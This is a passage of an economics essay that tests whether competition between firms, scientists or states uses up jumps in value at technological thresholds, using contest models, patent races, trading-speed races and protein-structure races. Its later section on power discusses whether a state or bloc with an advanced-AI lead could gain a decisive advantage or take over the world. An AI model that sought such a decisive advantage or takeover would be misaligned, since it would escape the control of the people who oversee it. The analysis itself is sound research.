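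The result may not hold if firms compete in other ways. For example, if they choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, the firm with the older technology can usually still make money. Because going second is then worth something, going first can also be worth something.

Price competition doesn't always lead to a race, either. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, Boyer and colleagues studied two firms that can invest repeatedly in a market whose future size is uncertain. Under a wide range of realistic conditions, the firms keep all their rents even though they compete on price. A later version, *Preemption and rent dissipation under price competition*, shows that this happens when the market grows at close to the risk-free interest rate or when demand is very volatile.

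Both conditions make waiting more valuable. If demand might collapse, a firm that waits can avoid paying for capacity it won't need. If the market grows almost as fast as money in the bank, a firm loses very little by waiting. In the constant-cost version of Barzel's example, raising growth from 2% to 4.5% would make a lone owner wait until the invention was worth ten times its cost, instead of 1.67 times, so a firm that rushed in would give up a lot.

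Hoppe's survey found few studies that tested these models directly, so it is hard to say which best describes real industries. The clearest support for preemption came from Genesove's study of American daily newspapers adopting offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the remaining one was less likely to adopt. This fits the idea that rivals make firms hurry, but a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a worse place to invest.

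American steelmakers seem to have been in much less of a hurry. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in making steel, was available from 1949, but the first major US producer didn't adopt it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of US capacity. The delay may have been sensible if the early furnaces were expensive or unreliable, so it doesn't rule out preemption. But having several competitors wasn't enough to make them adopt quickly.

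### Patents that start earlier also end earlier

The patent in the first example lasted forever. Real US patents last up to twenty years from filing, as Golden (2025) notes in *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*. A firm that files earlier therefore loses its exclusive rights earlier. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, argues that a patent race is partly a competition to have the patent expire sooner, which benefits the public.

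Firms can often file for a patent long before they have a useful product. Kitch points out that the inventor of xerography could patent the process when it made only poor copies of no practical use. He compares patents to mining claims, which let someone who has found signs of a mineral develop the site without competition. Critics replied that firms would race to make the claim and waste the gain from developing without competition. Duffy answers that a firm can file early without also moving its spending forward.

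Suppose a firm can file a twenty-year patent on the invention from the first example at almost no cost, and then develop it whenever it likes. The best time to develop it is still year 34, when development costs 33.3 coins. At 5 coins a year, the firm needs about eight years of exclusive income to earn that back, so the patent has to last until about year 42. Competition will therefore bring the filing date forward to about year 22, but the firm will still wait until year 34 to develop the invention.

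The firm makes no profit, just as in Barzel's race, but here the 12.2 coins go to the public instead of being wasted. The public gets free use of the invention from year 42 onwards, assuming it is still worth 5 coins a year.

If firms race to develop the invention, it arrives in year 23 and is worth exactly what it costs, whereas if they race only to claim it, it arrives in year 34 and is worth three times its cost. So a lack of profit doesn't show that the jump has disappeared, because the public may have received the gain.

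Abramowicz warns that a patent claimed early may have too few years left by the time the invention is worth developing. Firms may file early because a patent gives them the option to develop an invention that could turn out to be worthwhile, even if it probably won't. In the example, a patent filed in year 20 would have only six years left in year 34. The income from those years would be worth about 26 coins, less than the development cost of 33, so the owner would leave the invention undeveloped.

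## How much of a prize the contestants spend

To win a race over dates, a firm must act early, while the technology is still expensive. In many other contests, the amount spent matters more than the date, and whoever spends more on research, lobbying or lawyers is more likely to win. Economists who study such contests usually ask what share of the prize the contestants spend in total. For the gun makers, the prize is what the owner of the first fast gun will earn beyond ordinary costs, and the share of it they spend competing shows how much of the gain competition offsets.

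### A lottery with tickets for sale

The standard model is the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a lottery in which each coin buys one ticket. If you spend x coins and everyone else spends Y coins in total, your chance of winning is x/(x + Y). For a prize worth V, your expected gain is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

One more coin adds V × Y/(x + Y)² to your expected winnings, so you should keep spending until this falls to 1. If there are N equal rivals who all reason this way, Y is (N − 1)x. Each of them therefore spends V × (N − 1)/N², and

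total spending = V × (N − 1)/N.

Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, get the same share when they assume that contestants care only about money. For a prize of 100 coins, it works out like this:

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
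| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If two rivals spend half of the prize on both sides of a threshold, the jump in value stays the same in relative terms. Suppose the prize is 10 coins just below the threshold and 1,000 coins just above it. Together, the rivals spend 5 coins below the threshold and 500 above it, so their combined gain rises from 5 coins to 500. That is the same hundredfold jump as without competition, and it is just as large when measured in years of past progress. Competition shrinks the relative jump only if the share the rivals spend rises at the threshold.

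More rivals would raise the share of the prize that contestants spend. Suppose entry costs one coin. With a prize of 100 coins, the tenth rival expects to gain exactly one coin from the contest, which just covers the entry fee, so ten enter. Together they spend 90 coins on tickets and 10 on entry, which equals the whole prize. If the prize rises to 10,000 coins, a hundred enter and again spend the whole prize. So in this model, the contestants' net gain doesn't jump when the prize does, because new rivals can enter.

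Spending may also affect the chances of winning more or less strongly than it does in a lottery. Tullock allowed for this by raising each contestant's spending to a power R before working out the chances. If you spend four times as much as your only rival, your odds are 2 to 1 when R is 0.5, 4 to 1 when R is 1 and 16 to 1 when R is 2. Two equal rivals together spend R/2 of the prize, so for a prize of 100 coins they spend 25, 50 and 100 coins respectively.

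With R at 3, the formula gives total spending of 150 coins for a prize of 100, and economists argued for years about whether rivals would spend more than a prize is worth. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the formula doesn't apply in this case, because anyone who expected to lose money would spend nothing instead. Contestants have to vary their spending unpredictably. On average, two contestants together spend no more than the prize is worth, and they spend its full value if they can choose any amount.

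### When the highest spender always wins

As R grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. Two firms racing to build the better product are in roughly this position if customers buy only the better one, because the loser can't recover its research spending.

Suppose two firms each value the prize at 100 coins, and both must pay their bids, win or lose. Neither can settle on a fixed bid. If one always bid 40, the other would bid 41, and they would keep outbidding each other up to 100. A firm would then do better to bid nothing, which would let its rival win with a single coin. Instead, each firm picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against a rival who does this, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings equal the 30 coins it costs. Each firm spends 50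 coins on average and expects no net gain. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found that expected bids add up to the full prize for any number of rivals who value it equally, even if some of them stay out.

The result changes if one firm values the prize more. Suppose the stronger firm values it at 100 coins and the weaker at 60. The weaker firm will never bid more than 60, so the stronger doesn't need to either. The stronger firm bids at random between 0 and 60. The weaker does the same 60% of the time and gives up the other 40%.

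| | Stronger firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 60 |
| Average bid | 30 | 18 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
| Expected gain | 40 | 0 |

Total spending is 48 coins, and the stronger firm keeps 40, the difference between the two valuations. The general formula for two firms, which Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, gives, is

total spending = v₂/2 + v₂²/(2v₁),

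where v₁ is the higher valuation and v₂ the lower. If the threshold raises the stronger firm's valuation to 1,000 and does nothing for the weaker, spending falls to about 32 coins and the stronger firm keeps 940. A jump in value that only one contestant can use survives almost completely.

Baye and colleagues show that one strong firm facing any number of equally weak rivals still keeps the whole difference between what the prize is worth to it and what it is worth to them. The leader's gain therefore depends on how strong its best rival is, so a new rival reduces that gain only if it is stronger than the existing ones.

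The firms could instead differ in ability. Suppose both value the prize at 100 coins, but the weaker firm gets only 0.6 units of useful research for each coin. The contest plays out as before, except that the weaker firm now spends 30 coins to get its 18 units. Together the firms spend 60 of the 100 coins, and the stronger still keeps 40.

Firms may not know each other's valuations either. If each firm knows only its own valuation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 coins, Yoon's formulas give average total spending of about 33 coins. The firm that values the prize more wins it, and its valuation averages about 67 coins, so roughly half of the prize's value is left after spending. A firm that values the prize highly has a larger advantage than its rival expects, so it doesn't have to spend all of that advantage on bidding.

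These results would be hard to check from a single case because total spending matches the prize only on average. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries calculated that two equal rivals together spend more than the prize half of the time, and that a very large number of equal rivals do so 44% of the time. A race in which the rivals spent twice the value of the prize would be consistent with the model, as would one in which they spent a quarter of it.

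### What people spend in experiments

People in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the lottery model predicts. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues describe, pairs of people competed for an eight-dollar prize. With R at 1, they spent 56% of the prize on average, compared with a prediction of 50%. With R at 3, they spent 84%, which is far below the old prediction of 150% but reasonably close to the corrected one.

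Those pairs were fairly restrained. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed many contest experiments and found a median overspend of 72%. At that rate, two equal rivals would together spend 86 coins on a prize of 100 instead of 50, and four would spend 129. Possible explanations include mistakes, misjudged probabilities and enjoyment of winning. According to *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), earlier analyses of pooled data from 30 Tullock experiments found that people overspend more when there are more contestants.

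Outside the laboratory, by contrast, contestants such as lobbyists seem to spend surprisingly little compared with the value of the policies at stake. Dickson and colleagues suggest that both observations could be right, because laboratory prizes are small and political prizes are large. In their model, extra prize money matters less to a contestant who is already getting a lot. If satisfaction rises with the square root of what a contestant receives, a prize a hundred times as large attracts only ten times as much spending, so the share of the prize spent falls by 90%.

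If this were true of firms facing a payoff threshold, it would be a serious problem for AI Impacts' argument, since the offset would be weakest for the most valuable thresholds. It seems more plausible for individuals than for large companies, whose shareholders presumably value the hundredth million about as much as the first. But spending might be low for other reasons, such as unequal rivals, and we can't tell from the low spending on lobbying which reason is responsible.

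### Research races with free entry

Another complication is that nobody knows when research will succeed. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled firms that each pay for a research programme at the start and then wait. A bigger programme has a higher chance of success each year, and the first firm to succeed gets the whole prize.

In a simple version, a laboratory costs 10 coins to set up and then has a 5% chance per year of making the discovery. The prize is worth 100 coins on the day of the discovery, and the interest rate is 5%. With N laboratories, the prize is worth on average 100 × N/(N + 1) in today's coins.

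| Laboratories | Average wait | Total spent | Expected value of the prize today | Expected gain for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 5 years | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | 2.2 years | 90 | 90 | 0 |

If the prize equals the discovery's full value to society, two laboratories would be best. But a third can expect to win 25 coins by spending 10, so it enters, and others follow until there are nine and the expected gain from entering is zero. The last seven laboratories spend 70 coins to bring the discovery forward by about eight years on average, which is worth only 23 coins.

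The winner paid 10 coins for a prize worth 100, while the other eight contestants lost 10 each. Anyone who calculated cost-effectiveness from the winner's accounts alone would find a tenfold return and might conclude that nothing had offset the jump in value. This is a problem for historical evidence, because successful projects tend to be much better documented than failed ones.

Loury's firms can also choose how much to invest. He found that each spends less as the number of rivals grows, but that the first discovery still comes earlier. Entry drives expected profits to zero only if very small programmes are inefficient, as with the 10-coin laboratory. If a firm can do useful research on any scale, and the first coin is always the most productive, some profit remains with any finite number of firms. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, report Loury's further conclusion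 that even with a fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society. Firms overinvest because they don't count the harm they do to their rivals' chances.

The excess is less certain if the winner receives only part of the discovery's value. If this discovery were worth 1,000 coins to society and the winner still received 100, nine laboratories would be the right number. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, conclude that competition in research increases innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". They also find that competition in selling existing products reduces innovation.

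### When a small lead ends the race

In Loury's model, a laboratory that has worked for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that opened today, so no laboratory can be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, instead assume that experience improves a laboratory's chances, and find that there can then be almost no competition.

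In the first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm could make a profit alone, but two would both lose money if they kept going until one of them won. Suppose firm A started a day before firm B. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where finishing the race is worthwhile even against a competitor. B will still be a day short of that point and will have to quit. Because B can foresee this, it drops out immediately to avoid spending more, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

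Even a firm with a good chance of winning will therefore drop out of the race unless it has some chance of becoming the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen, for example, when research has stages. A firm that is behind may be lucky and make a preliminary discovery first, and its rival may then drop out.

Secrecy can also allow leapfrogging. In another of their models, firms need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than double the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only after making its own. A firm gives up if it is two or more steps behind. If it is one step behind, it sometimes quits and sometimes tries to catch up.

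Suppose the prize is 100 coins, one step costs 5 coins, and two steps in the same period cost 12.

| Position at the start | Total spent | Gain left for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leader needs 6 steps, rival is 2 behind | 30 | 70 for the leader |
| Both need 6 steps | 72 | 14 each |
| Leader needs 10 steps, rival is 2 behind | 50 | 50 for the leader |
| Both need 10 steps | 100 on average | 0 |

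When the firms start level and the race is long, they spend the whole prize on average. They research intensively until one gets ahead, and the leader then continues alone at a cheaper pace. But if one firm starts two steps ahead, the others don't compete, and the leader spends only what the work itself costs. The sooner firms see what their rivals are doing, the smaller the lead needed to deter them.

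This is a problem for the assumption that several interested firms will be enough to offset the gain. Beyond the necessary cost, the same two firms could spend all of the gain or none of it, depending on a difference at the start that an outsider might not notice. But Fudenberg and colleagues take the head start as given. If firms can see that a small lead will be worth 50 or 70 coins, they will presumably compete for it, and some of the gain may be gone before the race seems to start.

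### Spending that only raises wages

The coins a contestant spends become someone else's income, though they have been counted as used up so far. Suppose only ten gunsmiths in the country know enough to work on a fast gun, and gun makers raise their pay from 8 coins each to 80. If the gunsmiths were already working as hard as they could, the fast gun arrives no sooner. The extra 720 coins come out of the makers' gain and go to the gunsmiths.

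A maker's accounts would look the same if those 720 coins had paid for wasted metal, with a high cost for the fast gun and no jump in net value to the makers. But because the coins went to gunsmiths, the country as a whole still gets the jump in value, and the gunsmiths receive it. Similarly, Baye and colleagues consider a regulator who awards a monopoly to whoever lobbies hardest. They note that the lobbying money can go to the regulator as bribes, in which case the regulator gains what the firms spend.

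The best evidence that this happens in research comes from Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes to pay, and training more scientists takes years. Goolsbee compared US survey data on scientists' and engineers' wages with federal research spending and found that more spending raised wages significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30 to 50% too high.

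If so, research really increases by about 67 to 77% as much as spending does, and the rest of the extra money goes to higher pay for the same work. Goolsbee studied government funding, and a private race might be different. A sudden race could easily raise wages more, because there would be even less time to train new researchers. Over a decade or two, high wages should attract new people and the effect should shrink.

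### Measured races: trading speed

Stock traders have run a race in which the technical measure is unusually easy to observe. A futures contract in Chicago and an investment fund traded around New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date, and the first trader to notice can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one.

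*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured these opportunities with millisecond data from 2005 to 2011. As traders got faster, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded stayed at roughly 0.08 index points. The estimated total profit for this one pair of products was around $75 million a year. How often the opportunities appeared depended mostly on how much prices were moving.

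Firms paid a lot for small improvements in speed. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. In one model of this competition, firms keep entering until their total spending on speed equals the total prize. Ordinary investors ultimately pay for it, because dealers who expect faster traders to trade against their outdated prices set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices.

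This is close to the pattern AI Impacts describes, in that a valuable prize attracted effort and a technical measure improved dramatically without a matching jump in value. Most of the improvement was probably useless to anyone but the winner, since it is hard to see who else benefits if prices in New York catch up with Chicago a tenth of a second sooner.

The price data don't include the firms' costs. Full offset follows from the free-entry assumption, which the study doesn't test. A constant prize would be equally compatible with a few firms earning enormous profits every year.

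*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) identifies who takes part in races to trade, using messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015. Ordinary market data show only successful trades, but these messages include the attempts that arrived too late. Shares in a typical large British company had about one race per minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but races made up around a fifth of all trading volume. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill extrapolated from these results to estimate a prize on the order of $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

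Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins, so they may have a lasting advantage and keep much of the prize, like the bidder who values it at 100 against a rival's 60. But they also accounted for more than 80% of the losses, so they may be equally fast and spend most of the prize competing with each other. Finding out would require comparing the $5 billion with what the firms spend on cables, computers and engineers, excluding any part of the engineers' pay that is just a higher price for the same people.

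### Measured races: protein structures

Scientists compete to publish first, and much of what they give up to win is the quality of their work. Charles Darwin spent years working on a full account of natural selection. In 1858 he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea, and decided to publish a short sketch instead.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models researchers who have ideas at random times, keep them secret, and decide how long to work on them before publishing. A researcher gets nothing if a rival publishes first. Roughly, it is worth continuing as long as the percentage growth in the work's value is greater than the chance of being beaten over the same period. If another week would make a paper 2% more valuable but there is a 3% chance that a rival will publish during that week, it is better to publish now. More frequent ideas raise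 the risk of being beaten, so they lead to shorter projects and, unless research tools are improving, to worse papers.

The researchers in this model keep part of the gain. A researcher doesn't know whether anyone else has had the idea yet, so taking more time still has some benefit. In Fudenberg and Tirole's race over dates, by contrast, each firm can see its rival and knows exactly when it has to move.

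In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested a similar theory on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the finished structure. The archive also contains objective measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the positions of atoms. Hill and Stein used information available beforehand to estimate how important each structure was likely to be, and compared the more promising targets with the less promising ones.

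More promising protein targets attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. The lower quality probably wasn't because important proteins are harder to work with, since harder proteins should have taken longer. Hill and Stein found weaker versions of the same patterns among structural genomics groups, whose funders wanted many structures and cared less about who published first. This is what we would expect if competition caused much of the haste.

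So competition seems to use up part of the extra value of a promising target. The size of that part is harder to estimate, because nobody has a price for a slightly blurred protein structure, and other scientists benefit from having it sooner. The archive also doesn't record what the losing teams spent or how much work they abandoned before depositing anything.

The prize for being first is also smaller than scientists seem to think. In another study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein compared teams that narrowly won a race with teams that narrowly lost. The losers were 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, but still received about 45% of the two teams' combined citations. If only citations mattered, the teams would be competing for the 10-point difference between 45% and 55% of the citations. Two equal teams would together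 put in effort worth 5 of those points in a Tullock contest, and all 10 in an all-pay auction. The structural biologists that Hill and Stein surveyed expected losing to hurt them more than it did, so they may well have been rushing to win a larger prize than the real one.

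## When a jump in value survives competition

The structural biologists overestimated the prize they were competing for. People can also fail to notice a prize, and then nobody competes for it.

### Thresholds that nobody foresees

Suppose gun makers don't know that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful at 500 m/s. They keep making slightly faster guns to get slightly better sales, and one year an ordinary improvement takes them past the threshold. The new gun costs 10 coins to make instead of 9 and is worth 1,200 coins instead of 12. The gain on each gun, which the maker and the buyer share, rises from 3 coins to 1,190.

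Foresight is usually a matter of degree. Suppose makers think there is a 5% chance that a threshold worth 1,000 coins exists, and the only way to find out is to reach it. They will spend at most 50 coins trying, because that is what the attempt is worth on average. If the threshold turns out to be real, they are 950 coins better off. In general, if V is the value of the threshold and p is the chance people gave it beforehand, competition can sensibly use up at most pV, so the gain left over is at least

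V − pV = (1 − p)V.

Half of the gain survives competition if people gave the threshold a 50% chance, but as little as a twentieth might survive if they were 95% sure of it.

This changes if people can settle the question early. For example, a cheap experiment might show that the threshold is real while reaching it is still far too expensive. Makers would then have years to compete for it, and their spending could offset the gain as usual. A surprise matters most when people think of a project so late that they could already carry it out at a profit. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) suspects this happened with the bomb.

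One reply is that people know surprises happen and will pay to look for them. Suppose it costs 100 coins to test a chemical compound, and one compound in a thousand makes a drug worth 100,000 coins. On average, each test returns what it costs. If firms test 50 compounds a year, they spend 5,000 coins and expect to get 5,000 back. A graph of expected value over time would be a straight line, but the actual value will stay at zero for 20 years on average and then rise by 100,000 coins in a day.

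Value can jump even when expectations are smooth, because a good forecast only has to be right on average. For example, a compound might be worth 100 coins before a test. After the test, it has a one in a thousand chance of being worth 100,000 coins, and is otherwise worth nothing. The average is still 100 coins, but the compound is never worth close to that after the test.

Spending also matches value only on average. The firms pay 100 coins for a drug worth 100,000 if the first test succeeds, but 300,000 coins if they need 3,000 tests. The jump in value on the day of the discovery is the same size either way, because the firms have already spent the money.

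Surprises tend to average out across a whole economy. Suppose there are 10,000 independent projects a year, each with a 1% chance of producing a gain of 10,000 coins. The total will be about a million coins a year, rarely more than 20% above or below that. Now add one project a year with a 1% chance of producing 100 million coins. The expected total doubles, but in 99 years out of 100 the actual total is still about a million, and in the other year it is about 100 million. So the reply works for total value when there are many surprises of similar size, but not when a single one could be worth more than all the rest combined.

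### Cheap copies

A threshold that everyone foresees can still be worth much more to users than its developer can charge them. Suppose a product costs 900 coins to develop and 10 coins per unit to make. Ten buyers each value a unit at 100 coins. Rivals then learn to copy the product, which brings the price down to 10 coins, and ten more people buy one.

| | First ten buyers | Next ten buyers, after copying |
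|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of making the units | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of development | 900 | 0 |
| Price per unit | 100 | 10 |
| Buyers' gain | 0 | 900 |
| Makers' gain | 0 | 0 |
| Net value | 0 | 900 |

The launch creates no net value, as AI Impacts' argument implies. The jump in net value comes later and goes entirely to users, so it never appears in the makers' accounts.

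The sooner rivals can copy a product, the less a developer is willing to spend on it. If they could copy it after only five sales, development would be worth 450 coins to the developer. Assuming the cost of development falls by 10% a year, the launch would come about seven years later, and the other fifteen buyers would gain 1,350 coins between them. Weaker protection therefore delays the users' gain but makes it larger. If rivals could copy the product immediately, no firm would develop it for profit, and users would have to wait for someone with another motive, such as a government.

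AI Impacts concludes that easy copying may amplify an existing jump in value, but probably can't create one. It is responding to the worry that one advanced AI system could quickly become a huge number of them. It points out that almost every product takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop. A new audio player, for example, can spread to many machines, but on each machine it only replaces a slightly worse audio player.

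The dampening argument seems right for ordinary upgrades. If the next ten buyers could already get an older version worth 95 coins for 10, the new one would make them only 50 coins better off in total, instead of the 900 they would gain if they had no older version. But at a payoff threshold, the older version is much worse by definition. High development costs can hide the jump at launch, but they don't recur with each copy.

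Innovators seem to keep very little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, studied US businesses from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that most of the benefits of new technology went to consumers. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarises the study, innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first. That share shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied their innovations, so they kept about 2.2% overall.

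If innovators competed only for the 2.2% of the gain that Nordhaus estimated they keep, using up the whole prize would offset no more than that share. The true offset is probably larger, because Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so some research costs may already have been subtracted. The share also varies between industries. Weather forecasters rely on public knowledge and can keep almost none of the gain from improving it, whereas drug companies with strong patents may keep a lot.

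These figures are averages over half a century of mostly gradual progress, so they aren't evidence that value often jumps. They suggest that if it did, users would get most of the gain, though perhaps not all at once. If innovators' profits shrink by 20% a year, they take about three years to halve, so prices may fall gradually.

How much people spend depends on how much of the gains they expect to keep, which they can badly misjudge. NBER describes a calculation for computer, software and telecommunications firms in the late 1990s. If those firms could have kept 90% of the gains from their innovations, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. On Nordhaus's estimates of what innovators keep, it should have risen by only $400 billion. Investors who expect to keep fifteen times too much may spend a lot on development and never recover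 the money. Users still gain from the products, but partly at the investors' expense, so net value jumps by less than users' gains.

### Power over a rival

AI Impacts raises the problem of payoff thresholds for both economic value and the ability to take over the world. But its reply, the gun example, covers only what makers earn and what buyers get for their money. Power is different because it depends on what the other side has.

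Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have 1,000 coins to spend on their armies. A new weapon would be worth as much in a fight as 800 coins of ordinary arms. The table shows each state's strength after it spends the rest of its money on ordinary arms.

| | A's strength | B's strength | A ÷ B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new weapon | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| A gets the weapon for nothing | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 2,800 |
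| Each spends 400 on a race, and only A succeeds | 1,400 | 600 | 2.3 | 2,000 |
| Each spends 400, and both succeed | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.0 | 2,800 |
| Only A tries, and pays 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

When only A succeeds, the two states have together spent 800 coins on a weapon worth 800. That is no better value per coin than ordinary arms, so their combined strength hasn't changed. But A is now more than twice as strong as B. Neither side can get its money back, so B's 400 coins don't reduce A's advantage. A's lead is larger in relative terms than if it had got the weapon for free, because B has wasted money it could have spent on its army.

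In the last row, A pays full price and B keeps its money, so A could have been just as strong with ordinary arms. The cost therefore prevents a jump in power, unless A takes the 800 coins from civilian spending. In that case, A ends up with a strength of 1,800 against B's 1,000, though its citizens are poorer and may have got no more security per coin than before.

B might not wait for A to finish. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that can invest in a large and rapid increase in military power. In the model, if a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off. This threat deters the first state from investing, even if the weapon itself would be cheap, and there is no war.

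But if the rival can't see the investment, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late for the rival to respond. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. As Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, the more effective such attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

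Governments are often surprised by what their rivals can do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If rivals can't tell how close a state is to a threshold, they can't reliably deter it from crossing.

B could also catch up later. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay introducing a report by the research organisation RAND, Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors partly because other countries imitated them. These cases are good evidence that leads tend to erode, but it is less clear that leads erode before the leader can use them.

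Kokotajlo (2019) argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted. He concluded that a power 30 years ahead of the rest could probably have taken over the world, and that if progress were ten times faster, a lead of three years might be enough. But rivals would also be moving faster, as he later recognised. A three-year lead would then contain as many new ideas as a 30-year lead did before, so it might be almost as hard to build up.

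Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated two economic blocs with advanced AI, one of which starts with a temporary lead. The model includes ways a lead can reinforce itself. For example, better AI increases income, which pays for more computer hardware, which can run more AI. The gap between the blocs eventually closed in only about 20% of the simulations.

Increasing the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made large gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to productivity, the share of simulations in which the leader became a hundred times richer within 20 years rose from 46% to 62%. In about 96% of the simulations with a gap that large, a technological lead directly caused further gains in technology.

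These percentages aren't forecasts, because Sytsma chose the model's settings at random from very wide ranges and assumed that AI can replace human labour in every task. But if a lead can grow like this, it is soon worth far more than the winner spent to get it.

### When more money doesn't help

A lead that could grow a hundredfold ought to attract enormous spending beforehand, but the rivals may not have that much money. Suppose two firms compete for a prize that goes to whichever spends more, and each has only 500 coins. If the prize is worth 1,000 coins, both firms spend everything they have, each has an even chance of winning, and neither expects a net gain. If the prize rises to 10,000 coins, they still spend only 1,000 in total, so their combined net gain rises from zero to 9,000 coins, a proportionally larger jump than the tenfold rise in the prize.

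Outside investors would normally remove such a limit, since they would lend 1,000 coins for an even chance of winning 10,000. They are less likely to help if the firm can't explain its idea without giving it away, or if the prize is larger than anyone could finance. In Sytsma's extreme example of the second problem, one economy is a hundred times larger than another and invests a tenth of its output in hardware. The smaller economy would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that investment.

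Spending more may also fail to speed up the work. Suppose a project has ten steps, each step depends on the result of the one before, and none can take less than a year. Working at full speed costs 240 coins, and finishing in ten years is worth 600, both in today's coins. A single firm would make 360 coins. It might be willing to pay another 300 to finish in five years, but no amount of spending would make that possible.

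Rivals can still use up some of the gain by doing the same work. If several firms start together and each has an equal chance of finishing first, the results are:

| Firms | Total spent | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 360 |
| 2 | 480 | 120 |
| 3 | 720 | −120 |

A third firm would pay 240 coins for a one-in-three chance of winning 600, so it stays out. Two competing firms use up two-thirds of the gain that one firm would have made alone. If the second firm learns of the project a year late and cannot catch up, it also stays out, and the first firm keeps the full gain of 360 coins.

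The firms could instead compete by starting earlier, provided the first step was possible years ago but wasn't worth paying for. If the first step depends on a scientific discovery made last week, no firm could have started much sooner.

Some projects can't be done on a small scale. Grace compares them to toothpaste that comes only in large buckets. If buckets are the only way to get toothpaste, you will probably buy one, and it will be a good deal. But if small tubes are also available, the bucket is probably a bad deal.

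For example, suppose a bucket of toothpaste costs 60 coins and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a tube costs 6 and is worth 50. The buyer gains 44 coins from the tube, and won't spend another 54 on a bucket to get 50 coins' worth of extra toothpaste. Without tubes, the same person buys the bucket and gains 40. Feeble early versions of a technology are like the tubes, because they let people get part of the benefit cheaply. If feeble versions aren't possible, people get nothing until they pay for the whole project, and then get all of the benefit at once.

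Spending can jump as suddenly as value. Grace points out that if a project is useless until someone has spent a huge amount on it, there is little reason to spend a small amount each year, unless some steps have to come before others. People might as well save up and pay for it all at once. Gross value and cost can therefore jump together, so an indivisible project isn't necessarily a bargain. The limit from the falling-costs model still applies if people have been watching the project's cost fall slowly. An indivisible project becomes a great bargain only if something else stops people from starting sooner, such as not knowing about it or being unable to raise the money.

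### Which kinds of value jump

The table assumes that gross value jumps in every case. Net value includes everyone's costs and gains, even those of firms that lose the race.

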